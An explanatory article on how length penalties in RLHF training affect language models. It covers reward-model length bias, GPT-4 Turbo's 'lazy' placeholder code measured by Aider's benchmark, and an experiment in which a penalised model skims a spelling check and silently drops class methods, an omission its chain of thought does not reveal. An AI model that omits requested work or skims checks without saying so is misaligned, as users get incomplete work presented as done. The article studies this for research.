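# Side Effects of Length Penalties in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

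## What is a length penalty, and why is one used?

A length penalty is a term or rule in the training of a language model that lowers the reward for longer answers. Developers use it in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model writes answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the kind of answer that received higher rewards. Models that learn from human preferences in this way tend to write longer and longer answers, and much of the added text is useless. A length penalty discourages this, but a model can use fewer tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) either by tightening its prose or by leaving out work that the user asked for. In programming, the omission can take the form of placeholder code, such as a comment reading "implement method here" in place of the method itself. It can also take the form of early stopping,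 where an answer ends before the task is complete without having reached a token limit.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns people's judgements about which of two answers they prefer into a reward for training a language model. It is used because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual sequence. Developers start with a model that already follows instructions. They collect comparisons, each with a prompt, two answers and a label for the preferred one. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The language model, now called the "policy", then answers a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts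 the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable.

The scores get their meaning from the comparisons. In the standard formulation, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ for a prompt x is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))]

and training looks for the scores r that make the raters' actual choices most probable. Only the difference between two scores counts. A gap of one point corresponds to a predicted preference of about 73 per cent, whether the scores are 0 and 1 or 50 and 51. The reward therefore has no natural unit, which becomes awkward once somebody has to decide how much of it a token should cost.

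A reward model is also only a stand-in for what users want, and reinforcement learning is very good at finding the places where the two part ways. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, describes the typical course: the training reward keeps climbing while the real quality of the answers peaks and then declines. Verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without helping anyone are among the examples. The classic safeguard is a second term in the reward:

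r(x,y) − β · D_KL(policy ‖ reference)

The reference is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. In practice, developers estimate the divergence by sampling an answer from the policy and comparing the log-probabilities that the two models assign to its tokens. The policy loses reward for text that the reference would rarely generate. This keeps the policy near its starting point but restrains length only indirectly, since a long answer can consist of probable sentences. Lambert's *Lecture 10* lists recent recipes for tool-using models, including those of GLM-5 and Kimi K3, that no longer use the KL term.

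Two further ideas come up constantly in work on length. One is group-relative training, of which GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is the best-known version. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer i receives an advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R in the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group)

which sets how strongly training reinforces it. Answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative one less so. An answer thus counts as good or bad only by comparison with its siblings.

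The other is the verifiable reward, where an automatic check replaces the reward model. The check tests whether the final number matches the known solution, or whether the program passes its test suite. The source of the reward and the rule for updating the policy are separate choices. For example, *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a training recipe from NVIDIA, uses GRPO throughout, first with a reward model for RLHF and later with automatic checks for mathematics and code. Much of the controlled evidence on length penalties comes from verifiable rewards, and it may not carry over to RLHF because answers grow longer for different reasons in the two settings.

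### Why answers grow

In RLHF, growth in response length starts with the raters. Lambert notes that longer answers can feel more thorough, helpful or trustworthy to someone who evaluates them quickly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that raters often find complex answers hard to evaluate. Length is easier to judge at a glance than correctness. A reward model trained on the raters' choices acquires a length bias, meaning it scores longer answers higher regardless of content. Policy training then makes answers longer for as long as that increases the reward.

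Outputs also grow in training with verifiable rewards, where no rater judges the answers. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer, which models make unnecessarily long for a marginally better chance of being right. In RLHF, the extra tokens may improve nothing but the score. Length inflation still occurs there, and in an RLHF run that the paper reports without any length control, the average chat answer doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

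Not every current reward model favours longer answers, though. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics, using correct answers of about 170 words and wordier versions of about 480. All five showed a length-related bias. An older model favoured the wordy versions. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the preference data against verbosity, scored the wordy versions lower and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Adding a length penalty to such a reward model penalises length twice.

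### The 2023 evidence on length and reward

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) made length a central topic in RLHF. Earlier researchers had noticed that answers get longer but mostly dismissed this as an artefact of the training algorithm. Singhal and colleagues asked how much of the apparent improvement from RLHF was due to longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences for helpful answers, using PPO, which is older than GRPO and estimates advantages with a separate learned network.

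| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Long-form question answering | Technical questions | Multi-turn dialogue |
| Source of the preferences | Human labels | Upvotes | Synthetic, from a language model |
| Mean answer length before and after RLHF, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
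| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The correlations were calculated within sets of eight answers to the same prompt, so they do not merely reflect that some questions need longer answers. To measure how much of the reward gain remained at equal length, the researchers grouped answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bucket. On WebGPT, only 2 per cent of the gain remained. That figure is based on limited data, because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths, but a run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, raised it only to 15 per cent. The share was higher on Stack partly because its answers were near the length limit from the start and could not grow much longer.

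The result that people remember is in the last row. Singhal and colleagues threw the reward model away and trained on

1 − |L/T − 1|

where L is the length of the answer and T a target length (156 tokens for WebGPT). This reward contains no information whatever about content. It reproduced most of the gains of ordinary RLHF in all three settings.

The judges' preferences may not have depended on length alone. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens, about half the length of the ordinary RLHF policy, yet came within two points of its win rate. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer text (141 tokens) but a win rate of only 48 per cent. Without the KL term, the length-only win rate on RLCD fell from 64 to 51 per cent. The researchers hypothesize that the KL term discourages repetitive padding, so the policy has to lengthen its answers with description.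 If so, some of the text that a length reward adds is useful, and a length penalty will remove some useful text along with the padding.

The win rates came from language models that simulate human annotators, and the researchers caution that these judges may share the bias under study. Later work supports this concern. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a version of AlpacaEval, an automatic chat benchmark, that controls for length. Controlling for length raised the benchmark's agreement with the LMSYS Arena, where human users vote between anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

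Length bias also depends on what people are rating. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness instead of helpfulness, the correlation between reward and length was about −0.3, perhaps because refusals are short and usually harmless. Training against this reward model did not lengthen answers.

They then tried to stop the growth, and a length penalty was one of the countermeasures. It took the form

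R′ = R + (1 − L/N) · σ

where N is roughly the mean length before training and σ a running estimate of the spread of rewards. An answer shorter than N earns a bonus and a longer one pays a charge. On RLCD this held the mean length to 72 tokens instead of 94. Simulated judges preferred the result to the ordinary RLHF policy 44 per cent of the time, a loss, though better than the 37 per cent of the model that had no RLHF at all. On WebGPT and Stack training failed to converge, which is to say that the reward did not rise. Variants such as a flat charge past a threshold failed in the same way, and stricter versions generally made matters worse.

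The other interventions in policy training also had mixed results. Tripling the KL weight, discarding long answers and rescaling the reward mostly shortened the output, but they often made the answers somewhat less preferred, and none worked in every setting. Rebalancing the preference data did better on Stack, which suggests that the reward model was the main source of the problem. The failures make sense if the policy could find few ways to raise its reward other than writing longer answers. The models were small by today's standards, and the study measured length, reward and preference, but not whether the penalised answers had become less complete.

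### What the penalty looks like

In its basic form the penalty subtracts a fixed amount for every token:

R = r(x,y) − λ · L(y)

Here r(x,y) is the score for answer y to prompt x, L(y) is the length of the answer in tokens, and λ is the penalty weight. (The "length penalty" of beam search, a method of choosing among candidate texts at generation time, is a different thing: it adjusts the ranking of candidates, often to avoid output that is too short, and trains nothing.)

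Suppose a user asks for a program with five functions. One answer contains all five, runs to 900 tokens and scores 2.0. Another contains four functions and a placeholder comment for the fifth, runs to 700 tokens and scores 1.7. With a penalty of λ = 0.001 per token, the complete program's score falls to 1.1 and the incomplete one's to 1.0. With λ = 0.002, the scores are 0.2 and 0.3, so training reinforces the placeholder. The ranking reverses when λ exceeds 0.3/200 = 0.0015, the difference in score divided by the difference in length. The penalty is the same whether the 200 extra tokens are padding or a function the program needs.

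Everything therefore turns on how λ compares with the gaps between scores, and since the scores have no natural unit, a value that is mild with one reward model can be severe with another. This is presumably why Singhal and colleagues multiplied their penalty by σ. Group-relative training adds a complication of its own. If all the answers in a group have the same score r, the penalty is the only thing that separates them, and the division by the standard deviation cancels λ:

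Aᵢ = (mean length − Lᵢ) / (standard deviation of length)

On such prompts, a tiny penalty has exactly as strong an effect as a large one. Li and colleagues note more generally that an additive length term affects the advantage even when the task reward is nearly the same for every answer.

Developers have varied the basic form in several ways. A target-length penalty increases with an answer's distance from a chosen length, whether the answer is longer or shorter. A penalty above a budget applies only past a threshold. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026), for example, applies no penalty to the first 2,000 tokens of a turn and subtracts about 0.1 from the reward near 5,000 tokens. It penalizes only successful runs, a restriction known as a quality gate. A group-relative penalty compares each answer's length with the lengths of other answers to the same prompt.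 In the recipe for the model Kimi k1.5, this term runs from +0.5 for the shortest answer to −0.5 for the longest, and wrong answers cannot receive the bonus.

A cap on response length can also discourage long responses, even without a length term in the reward. Wang and colleagues limited responses to 12,000 tokens during RLHF and did not apply overlong filtering, the common practice of excluding responses that hit the limit from the training update. Their reward model normally receives only the final answer, without the reasoning. If the reasoning is unfinished at the cap, the reward model receives the whole unfinished text instead and typically gives it a low score, because it was never trained on such text.

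Wang and colleagues report that RLHF made their models less repetitive and shortened their reasoning on simpler questions. Their 8-billion-parameter models also gained between 10 and 11 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, although the RLHF prompts included no competitive programming. The same models lost about 21 points on IFEval, a test of strict instruction following, which Wang and colleagues attribute to an overlap in prompts and to the reward model's preferences. These are effects of the whole RLHF stage, so the cap's contribution cannot be separated out, but they show that code performance can improve under pressure on length.

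The effect of a length penalty also depends on which tokens L(y) counts. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought and then a final answer, and the chain of thought can be much longer. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model used about 13,000 tokens on a typical competition mathematics problem, while a chat model without a reasoning phase averaged little more than 1,000 per answer. A penalty on the whole output therefore falls mostly on the reasoning, where any damage shows up as a wrong result or a skipped check. A penalty on the final answer affects what the user receives, where an omission leaves the answer incomplete. So evidence that a model can reason about mathematics in half the tokens is weak evidence that a penalised chat model will still give complete answers.

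## Did a length penalty make GPT-4 Turbo leave code unwritten?

The best-known chat model to return unfinished code is GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. Programmers who asked it for a whole file often received part of one, with comments in place of the rest, and they called the model "lazy". OpenAI trains its chat models with RLHF, but it has not published the cause of the unfinished code or said whether it penalised length when training this model. A length penalty would explain the behaviour well, though other explanations fit at least some of the reports. The evidence comes from user reports, company statements and tests of finished models, and includes no training experiments.

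### What the missing code looked like

Suppose a user wants a Python class for a bank account, with methods to deposit, withdraw, transfer and print a statement. The model can save tokens in several ways (the examples are invented). A placeholder comment takes the place of code, and it does most damage when the user wants a change to an existing file:

```python
class Account:
    # ... existing methods unchanged ...

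    def transfer(self, other, amount):
        self.withdraw(amount)
        other.deposit(amount)
```

A person understands what the comment means. A tool that overwrites the old file with this text deletes every method the comment refers to.

A stub has the right name and arguments but no working body:

```python
    def statement(self, month):
        pass  # TODO: list the month's transactions
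```

This is valid Python. It runs without an error and returns nothing, so the user may not discover the gap until much later.

The model can also omit methods without leaving any mark:

```python
class Account:
    def __init__(self):
        self.balance = 0

    def deposit(self, amount):
        self.balance += amount

    def withdraw(self, amount):
        self.balance -= amount
```

Here the transfer and statement methods are simply absent, and only a comparison with the request reveals it.

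Or the model does a sample of the work and gives the user instructions for finishing it:

```python
RATES = {"EUR": 1.0, "USD": 1.08}
# Follow this pattern to add the other 28 currencies
```

The comment costs perhaps ten tokens and the missing entries would have cost around two hundred, a saving that a per-token penalty rewards.

### From the first complaints to the April model

Complaints multiplied in late November 2023. *Has ChatGPT really gotten ‘lazy’?* (Matsakis, 2023) describes how startup founder Matthew Wensing asked for roughly 50 lines of code and received a few examples to use as a template. Another user asked for a table and got three rows with a request to fill in the rest, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Accuse OpenAI Of Nerfing The AI Bot*. App developer Nick Dobos asked for the game Pong in SwiftUI, a toolkit for Apple devices. Digital Trends reported that the model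 kept inserting placeholders and to-dos after he told it not to.

The model could often do the work it declined. According to The Daily Dot's *Dawg it won't listen*, Wensing had also asked for a list of the weeks up to May 2024. The model responded that it could not generate the full list, but produced it after Wensing showed it an example of the format. This suggests a change in the model's tendencies more than a loss of ability.

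Two OpenAI employees publicly attributed at least some of the problems to a known software bug. One was Owen Campbell-Moore, a product manager for the company's API, the interface through which other software calls its models. Then, on 8 December, OpenAI (2023) wrote from the ChatGPT account that it had not updated the model since 11 November, that the laziness "certainly isn't intentional", and that it was looking into a fix. In a second post, which Search Engine Roundtable reproduces, the company explained that it did not mean the model had "somehow changed itself". It said that perhaps only some prompts gave worse results, and that customers and staff might take a long time to notice.

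Further posts, collected in The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*, come closest to explaining how this could happen. OpenAI wrote that training runs on the same data can produce models that differ noticeably in style, refusals and test scores. It chooses which model to release using offline tests and A/B tests, which compare results from users given different models. If long coding requests are a small share of traffic, a model can do worse on them and still pass these tests because it does better on average.

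On 25 January 2024, OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) announced a new preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'" in which the model does not complete a task. The announcement does not explain the cause or describe the change. On 4 February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-4 "should now be much less lazy". Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will be 'much less lazy' in future* noted that it was not obvious how OpenAI had tackled the problem.

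Not everyone found the problem solved. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo with Vision. Paul Gauthier, who develops the open-source coding tool Aider, reported in *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* that the model was more prone to lazy coding than the earlier previews, and he had stronger evidence than anecdotes.

### How Aider's benchmark detects omitted code

Aider lets a language model edit the files of a programming project. Gauthier already had a benchmark of 133 short Python exercises, but GPT-4 Turbo was typically lazy on only two or three of them, the ones with the most code. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes a new benchmark designed to provoke this laziness and count how often it occurs.

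Gauthier searched nine popular open-source Python projects for long methods in classes at least twice the method's size. The methods also had to avoid using `self`, the variable through which a method accesses the rest of its object, so that they would work outside the class without rewriting. This produced 89 tasks. In each, the model has to turn one method into a stand-alone function of the same name and update the calls to it. The work is mostly copying the method's code, so a model that writes "include original method body" instead has skipped nearly all of it.

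To detect this, the benchmark uses Python's own parser to turn a program into a syntax tree. Each node is an element of the program, such as a function definition, an assignment or a variable name. The tree leaves out comments and layout, so the number of nodes measures how much code there is. The chosen methods have from 100 to more than 250 nodes. A stub with one argument and the body `pass` has four: the definition, the argument list, the argument and the `pass`.

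An answer passes if it meets four conditions:

- The edited file parses as valid Python. (A function that contains only a comment fails here, because Python requires a body.)
- A top-level function with the right name exists.
- That function has about as many nodes as the original method.
- The original class is still there, and has shrunk by about that number of nodes.

The last condition catches a model that moves the method correctly but abbreviates the rest of the class. Gauthier says the checks are "not a rigorous test" of the refactoring. They establish that the code has roughly been cut from one place and pasted in another, but they do not run it, so a function of the right size with an error in it would pass. Gauthier says the results correlate well with a cruder measure of laziness, the number of new comments containing an ellipsis.

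### Did the model get worse?

The scores depend heavily on the format in which the model has to write its edits. In Aider's older format, SEARCH/REPLACE blocks, the model quotes the old lines and then gives the new ones. In a unified diff, it marks each line as removed, added or unchanged. Switching to unified diffs raised some scores by tens of points, so only scores in the same column of this table are comparable.

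| Model version | Tasks passed, SEARCH/REPLACE | Tasks passed, unified diffs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 26% | 59% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 20% | 61%, later 50.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | above November's | 33.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, April 2024 | 21.4% | 34.1% |

Both June scores, the November baseline and the 61 per cent figure come from Gauthier's original write-up. The other exact figures are from his *Refactoring leaderboard*. Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* gives the January model's SEARCH/REPLACE block result only as a comparison.

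The older June model passed about 23 of the 89 tasks (26 per cent) and the newer November model about 18 (20 per cent). A difference of five tasks could easily be chance, but it is in the direction that users who remembered a more diligent GPT-4 would expect. The June model also did better despite a handicap, because 28 per cent of the files were too large for its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. It could attempt only about 64 of the tasks, so it could not have scored above 72 per cent.

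A pass rate is also a poor measure of laziness. The November model failed about 71 tasks in its baseline run and wrote lazy comments on 12, so at least 59 failures involved no such comment. Likely causes of those failures include edits that did not fit the file and code that did not parse. Comparing the number of lazy comments each model wrote under the same format would better show whether laziness increased.

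OpenAI meant the January model to be less lazy. It did better than the November model with SEARCH/REPLACE blocks but worse with unified diffs, and Gauthier concluded that overall it "seems lazier". The leaderboard results give his conclusion some support. The January model kept to the unified-diff format more often than the November model (47 per cent of the time against 39) but passed about 15 fewer tasks. Badly formatted edits therefore probably don't explain its lower score, and omitted code is a plausible reason. However, the November model scored 61 per cent when Gauthier introduced the format and 50.6 per cent on the leaderboard, so two results for the same model can differ by ten points.

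The April model's 34 per cent is a drop from the 50.6 or 61 per cent scored with the same edit format, though it is easily mistaken for an improvement on the November baseline of 20 per cent, which was measured with SEARCH/REPLACE blocks. With those blocks the April model scored 21.4 per cent, practically the same as November's, and it produced correctly formatted edits only 6.8 per cent of the time. Gauthier called it the laziest GPT-4 Turbo "by a significant margin", yet it is level with the January version on the leaderboard. On the short exercises it scored 62 per cent, against 63 to 66 per cent for the other GPT-4 models, a difference Gauthier considered probably insignificant, so the problem appeared mainly when the model had to write a lot.

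The benchmark supports the claim that GPT-4 Turbo left out code it had been asked to write, and that the January release did not clearly fix the problem. The evidence that it did this more than its predecessor is weak. The problem became less common in later models. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 92.1 per cent of the refactoring tasks, and Aider counted no lazy comments from OpenAI's o3 in a run of 225 other tasks in April 2025.

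### The case for a length penalty

The most direct testimony comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, in a late 2024 interview published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. Amodei said that models had once been too verbose, "ours and I think others as well", and that developers can reduce this by penalising long responses. If they do it crudely, he said, a model writing code will sometimes put "Rest of the code goes here" because it has learned that this shortens its output. He dismissed the theories that companies were saving on computing costs or that models work less hard over the winter break.

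Amodei describes this exact symptom and is in a position to know how such models are trained, so the mechanism is hard to dismiss as speculation. But he did not name GPT-4 Turbo, give figures or describe an experiment, and the head of a rival company would not ordinarily know what reward OpenAI used. His remark is one developer's testimony that a length penalty can make a model leave code unwritten.

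The circumstantial evidence also fits a length penalty, though it would look the same if anything else had given the model a general preference for short answers. A per-token penalty lowers the reward most for long answers, and GPT-4 Turbo left code unwritten on long refactoring tasks but seldom on short exercises. It could do the work, and often did when asked differently. A developer in 2023 had good reason to penalise length, because RLHF was making answers much longer.

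### The rival explanations

An output limit is the easiest rival explanation to set aside, at least in its simple form. OpenAI lets developers cap the number of tokens a model generates, but a model that hits the cap stops abruptly, perhaps in the middle of a line. It does not write a comment about the remaining methods and close the class. Fifty lines of code would also fall well short of any plausible limit. Dobos suspected instead that the model was simplifying its answer to fit everything into one message. A model could learn to do this if its developers capped responses during training and unfinished answers scored badly, as in the NVIDIA recipe by Wang and colleagues. The cause would then still be length pressure from training.

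System prompts, the instructions that an application places before the user's message, certainly affect length. Digital Trends reported that the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick had pointed out that ChatGPT's mobile app used a prompt that led to shorter answers. This may account for some complaints about ChatGPT, but Aider calls the model through the API with its own instructions and still got lazy comments on 12 tasks. Some users thought the new model followed instructions more literally and so needed more of them, but Dobos had given explicit instructions and the model ignored them.

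Preference data is a more serious rival explanation. Raters usually favour longer answers. John Schulman, who led this stage of training at OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024 that labelling one message at a time may add to verbosity, because a short reply that invites a follow-up looks less complete than one that covers everything. Ordinary preference data should therefore have discouraged placeholders. But a developer who wants less verbosity can select comparisons in which the shorter answer wins. Fein and colleagues found that a reward model trained on such data can favour brevity even over correctness. Such a model could then teach a policy to abbreviate code without any length term in the reward. Raters who did not run the code may also have mistaken a neat outline for a finished program, though no published evidence ties this to GPT-4 Turbo.

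Changes in serving, meaning the software and hardware that run a finished model, can alter its output without any retraining. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) documents a case from 20 February 2024, when a faulty optimisation made the model pick slightly wrong tokens. The result was nonsense, not well-formed code with parts missing. The software bug that the two employees mentioned in November may well have caused some of the early failures, but it is a less convincing explanation of the whole episode, since Gauthier was still measuring the behaviour in new versions of the model months later. Matsakis noted that shorter answers would save OpenAI money at a time when it was short of computing capacity, but found no evidence of a deliberate strategy.

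Some users suggested that ChatGPT, whose system prompt includes the current date, had learned from human writing that people do less in December. The developer Rob Lynch tested this by telling the model that it was either May or December, and the December answers were about 5 per cent shorter, according to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*. The researcher Ian Arawjo could not reproduce the effect. According to van der Watt's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, Arawjo objected that Lynch had used a statistical test unsuited to the data, and found no significant difference with a suitable one. Even a real difference of 5 per cent would hardly turn a complete program into a template, and the theory does not explain the April model's behaviour.

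No public statement by OpenAI's staff shows which of these possibilities is correct. Will DePue, who collected examples of the problem for the company, mentioned "a recent laziness issue" and attributed such oddities to repeatedly adjusting one model for many uses, as quoted in TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled*. His explanation is compatible with a length penalty, curated preference data, or an accident of one training run.

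### Incomplete answers where no penalty is documented

Other models also deliver less than users request, including many for which nobody has documented a length penalty. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek reasoning model three demanding prompts. Asked for a 1,000-word analysis, GPT-4o wrote 326 words and DeepSeek 130. Asked for at least eight challenges in aligning AI with human values, GPT-4o gave five. With an added instruction to be as exhaustive as possible, GPT-4o's analysis grew to 988 words, so it could write at that length but did not by default. The same instruction made its list answer slightly shorter. The experiment is very small, and the researchers also made the sampling more random when they added the instruction, so the effect of each change is unclear. They suggest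 that training for conciseness may be responsible, but did not test this.

A much larger test is LIFEBench, a benchmark of how well models follow instructions about length. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBENCH*, gave 26 models 360 writing and reasoning tasks in English and Chinese, each with ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 words and three kinds of instruction (exactly, at most, at least). For an exact target T and an answer of length L that falls short of it, the score is

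100 · exp(5 · (L − T)/T)

An answer 18 per cent shorter than requested scores about 40, and an answer half the requested length scores about 8. No model consistently scored above 40 when the target was 4,096 words or more.

Some models seemed unable to write at such length. In other cases, Zhang and colleagues saw what they call lazy strategies, such as ending the text early or refusing the task. These became much more common above 4,096 words and on average affected more than 10 per cent of outputs at 8,192. Token limits were seldom the cause. When the researchers requested up to 32,768 words, most of the models that failed stopped far short of their advertised maximum output.

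The benchmark tests prose and reasoning, not code, but its results suggest two reasons a model might stop early even without a length penalty. First, models misjudge how much they have written. On long targets, they fell short but reported higher word counts than they had reached. Second, they may have seen too few long answers in training. Two models that other researchers had trained specifically for long output scored 22 and 32 points higher at 8,192 words than the models they were built from.

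Nobody has documented a length penalty for these models, but many of them are commercial products, and their developers may have penalised length without saying so. Stronger evidence comes from an additional experiment by Zhang and colleagues on a base model, which had learned to predict text but had no training on human preferences. It also refused long tasks, even though it had never been trained with a length penalty, so at least that form of laziness can come from the text a model learns from.

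## Does a length penalty cause omissions in a controlled experiment?

In early 2026, Luc Feron and a co-author trained a small reasoning model on mathematics, with no length penalty and with penalties of several strengths, then tested it on other kinds of work. The model with the strongest penalty often returned Python classes with the last methods missing. This is the most direct evidence so far that a length penalty can make a model leave out code. However, the training used verifiable rewards rather than RLHF, and the evidence comes from very few tasks. The two researchers did the work in a sprint of about two weeks for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The Hugging Face account brikdavies, probably the co-author's, hosts the trained models.

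### The reward and the training runs

The model was Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters that writes a chain of thought before it answers. According to the model card, *RL Length Penalty Checkpoints*, each training step used 24 mathematics problems with eight answers to each, so 100 steps covered 2,400 problems. Training changed only a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter), and a weak KL term held the policy near the original model. The reward for each answer was

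R = accuracy × (1 − α · σ(z)), with z = (length − mean length) / (standard deviation of length)

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The length includes the chain of thought and the final answer. The mean and standard deviation cover only the correct answers to the same problem. σ is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The penalty weight α was 0, 0.05, 0.2 or 0.4 in the main runs and 0.6 in a further run.

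| Answer | Reward at α = 0.4 | Reward at α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, one standard deviation shorter than the mean | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Correct, of mean length | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Correct, one standard deviation longer than the mean | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Wrong, of any length | 0 | 0 |

The formula comes from Arora and Zanette's *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025). It acts as a simple quality gate: because the sigmoid is always below 1, a correct answer earns more than 1 − α however long it is, and a wrong one cannot make up the difference by being short. Arora and Zanette also used an idealised model that can represent any distribution over possible answers to show how the reward can shorten reasoning without reducing accuracy. Their argument covers only the problems used in training, so it guarantees nothing about other tasks, such as refactoring Python.

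The formula measures length in standard deviations from the mean, so an answer one standard deviation shorter than the mean earns 0.89 whether that difference is 2,000 tokens or 20. The pressure to be shorter than the other answers therefore does not ease as they all shrink.

The advantage of each answer is its reward minus the average reward of the other seven. Suppose all eight answers are correct and their rewards average 0.80. At α = 0.4, the shorter answer in the table then has an advantage of about +0.11 and the longer one about −0.11. If one of the eight is wrong, that answer's advantage is −0.80, while the short correct answer has +0.22 and the long one about +0.01. So training mostly rewards correctness on problems the model sometimes gets wrong, and only length separates the rewards on problems it always solves. Unlike standard GRPO, this setup does not divide the advantage by the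 standard deviation of the rewards, so a smaller α still weakens the pressure toward shorter answers.

On mathematics, the penalty worked as intended, cutting the model's output to about 15 per cent of its original length at the strongest setting. Feron and the co-author saw no decline in accuracy on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems published too late to be in the model's training data. However, they sampled only one answer per problem at each checkpoint. With 30 problems, a score near 65 per cent has a standard error of almost nine points, so the check can rule out a very large loss of accuracy but not a moderate one. Arora and Zanette's larger experiment is better evidence that a model can give shorter answers and stay accurate. Their 7-billion-parameter model used 30 per cent fewer tokens on the MATH dataset and lost one point of accuracy. On the easier GSM8K problems, it used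 about half as many tokens as before, with similar accuracy.

### Skimming instead of checking

In the first test outside mathematics, Feron and the co-author gave the model a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelt word, "independant", and asked it to count the spelling errors. The original Qwen3-4B recited the text word by word, checking each one, and was right 94 per cent of the time. After 100 training steps at α = 0.4, its accuracy fell to 84 per cent. In half of the wrong answers, the model had considered whether each paragraph contained a mistake and concluded that none did.

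Each figure comes from 100 attempts, so the errors rose from 6 to 16, and skimming accounts for about 8 of the 16. Without those 8, the two models would have been almost equally accurate. The loss appears to come more from a change of method than from the model becoming worse at spotting misspellings. When told to think step by step, the penalized model went back to checking every word. Its chain of thought otherwise shows it going through the text by paragraph from the start, rather than beginning to skim halfway through. The penalty evidently changed how the model approached the task, as well as shortening its sentences.

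Feron and the co-author put the drop at about 2.3 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a difference that large perhaps 2 to 4 per cent of the time, depending on the statistical test, so the evidence is only suggestive. All the attempts also used one text with one error, so they show how reliably the model handles that text but give little evidence about whether it would skim a different document or miss a less familiar misspelling.

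The test also compared the penalized model with the original model, not with one that had received the same mathematics training without a penalty, so some of the change could be an effect of the training itself. A length penalty would be expected to cause the shift towards a shorter method, but this test does not isolate the penalty's effect.

### Classes that stop partway

For code, Feron and the co-author used tasks from Aider's refactoring benchmark, in which the model moves a method out of its class. They also required the model to return the full refactored code, so it could not answer with a list of edits.

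The comparison included the original model, a model trained for 100 steps without a length penalty, and the most compressed model, which was trained for 100 steps at α = 0.4 and then 60 at α = 0.6. Each produced 50 answers per task. Accuracy fell sharply on two tasks, "diffsettings" and "config", and the researchers investigated why.

The compressed model wrote the new function correctly. It then began to write out the class, copied the methods that came before the one it had moved, and often stopped there. For example, if the task were to move `convert` out of a hypothetical class containing `load`, `check`, `convert`, `save` and `report`, in that order, the answer would contain a correct `convert` function and a class with only `load` and `check`. `save` and `report` would be missing, with no comment marking the omission.

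In both tasks, the share of answers that included a given method dropped sharply for methods after the extracted one. With 50 answers per task, the standard error of each share is at most about seven percentage points, so sampling error does not explain the drop.

In both classes, no method after the extraction point called the function that the model had moved, so the model only had to copy the rest. Feron and the co-author then rearranged the methods so that one after that point called the function and needed an edit. The model's performance recovered completely.

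This is the most informative result in the study because it shows that the model could still write a long class. The compressed model seems to have stopped once no edits remained. If it had skipped all unnecessary copying, it would also have dropped `load` and `check`, which were unchanged too. If it does stop after the last edit, the rearranged file may have been complete only because that edit came near the end, and unchanged methods after it might still have been omitted.

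A language model that read the chains of thought also could not tell from them that methods would be missing. In the spelling task, the skimming was visible in the reasoning. A developer who relied on reading the chain of thought would therefore have caught the skimming but missed the omitted methods.

### Did the model keep the essence of the task?

Feron and the co-author are fairly unconcerned about the missing methods. They call the omission a nuanced form of laziness because the model makes every critical change and drops only text that already exists in the user's file. This view has some merit. The model carried out all three of the benchmark's instructions (move the method, keep its name, update the calls), and a programmer who asked a colleague for the same change might be happy to see just the altered lines. Many coding tools prompt for edits in that form.

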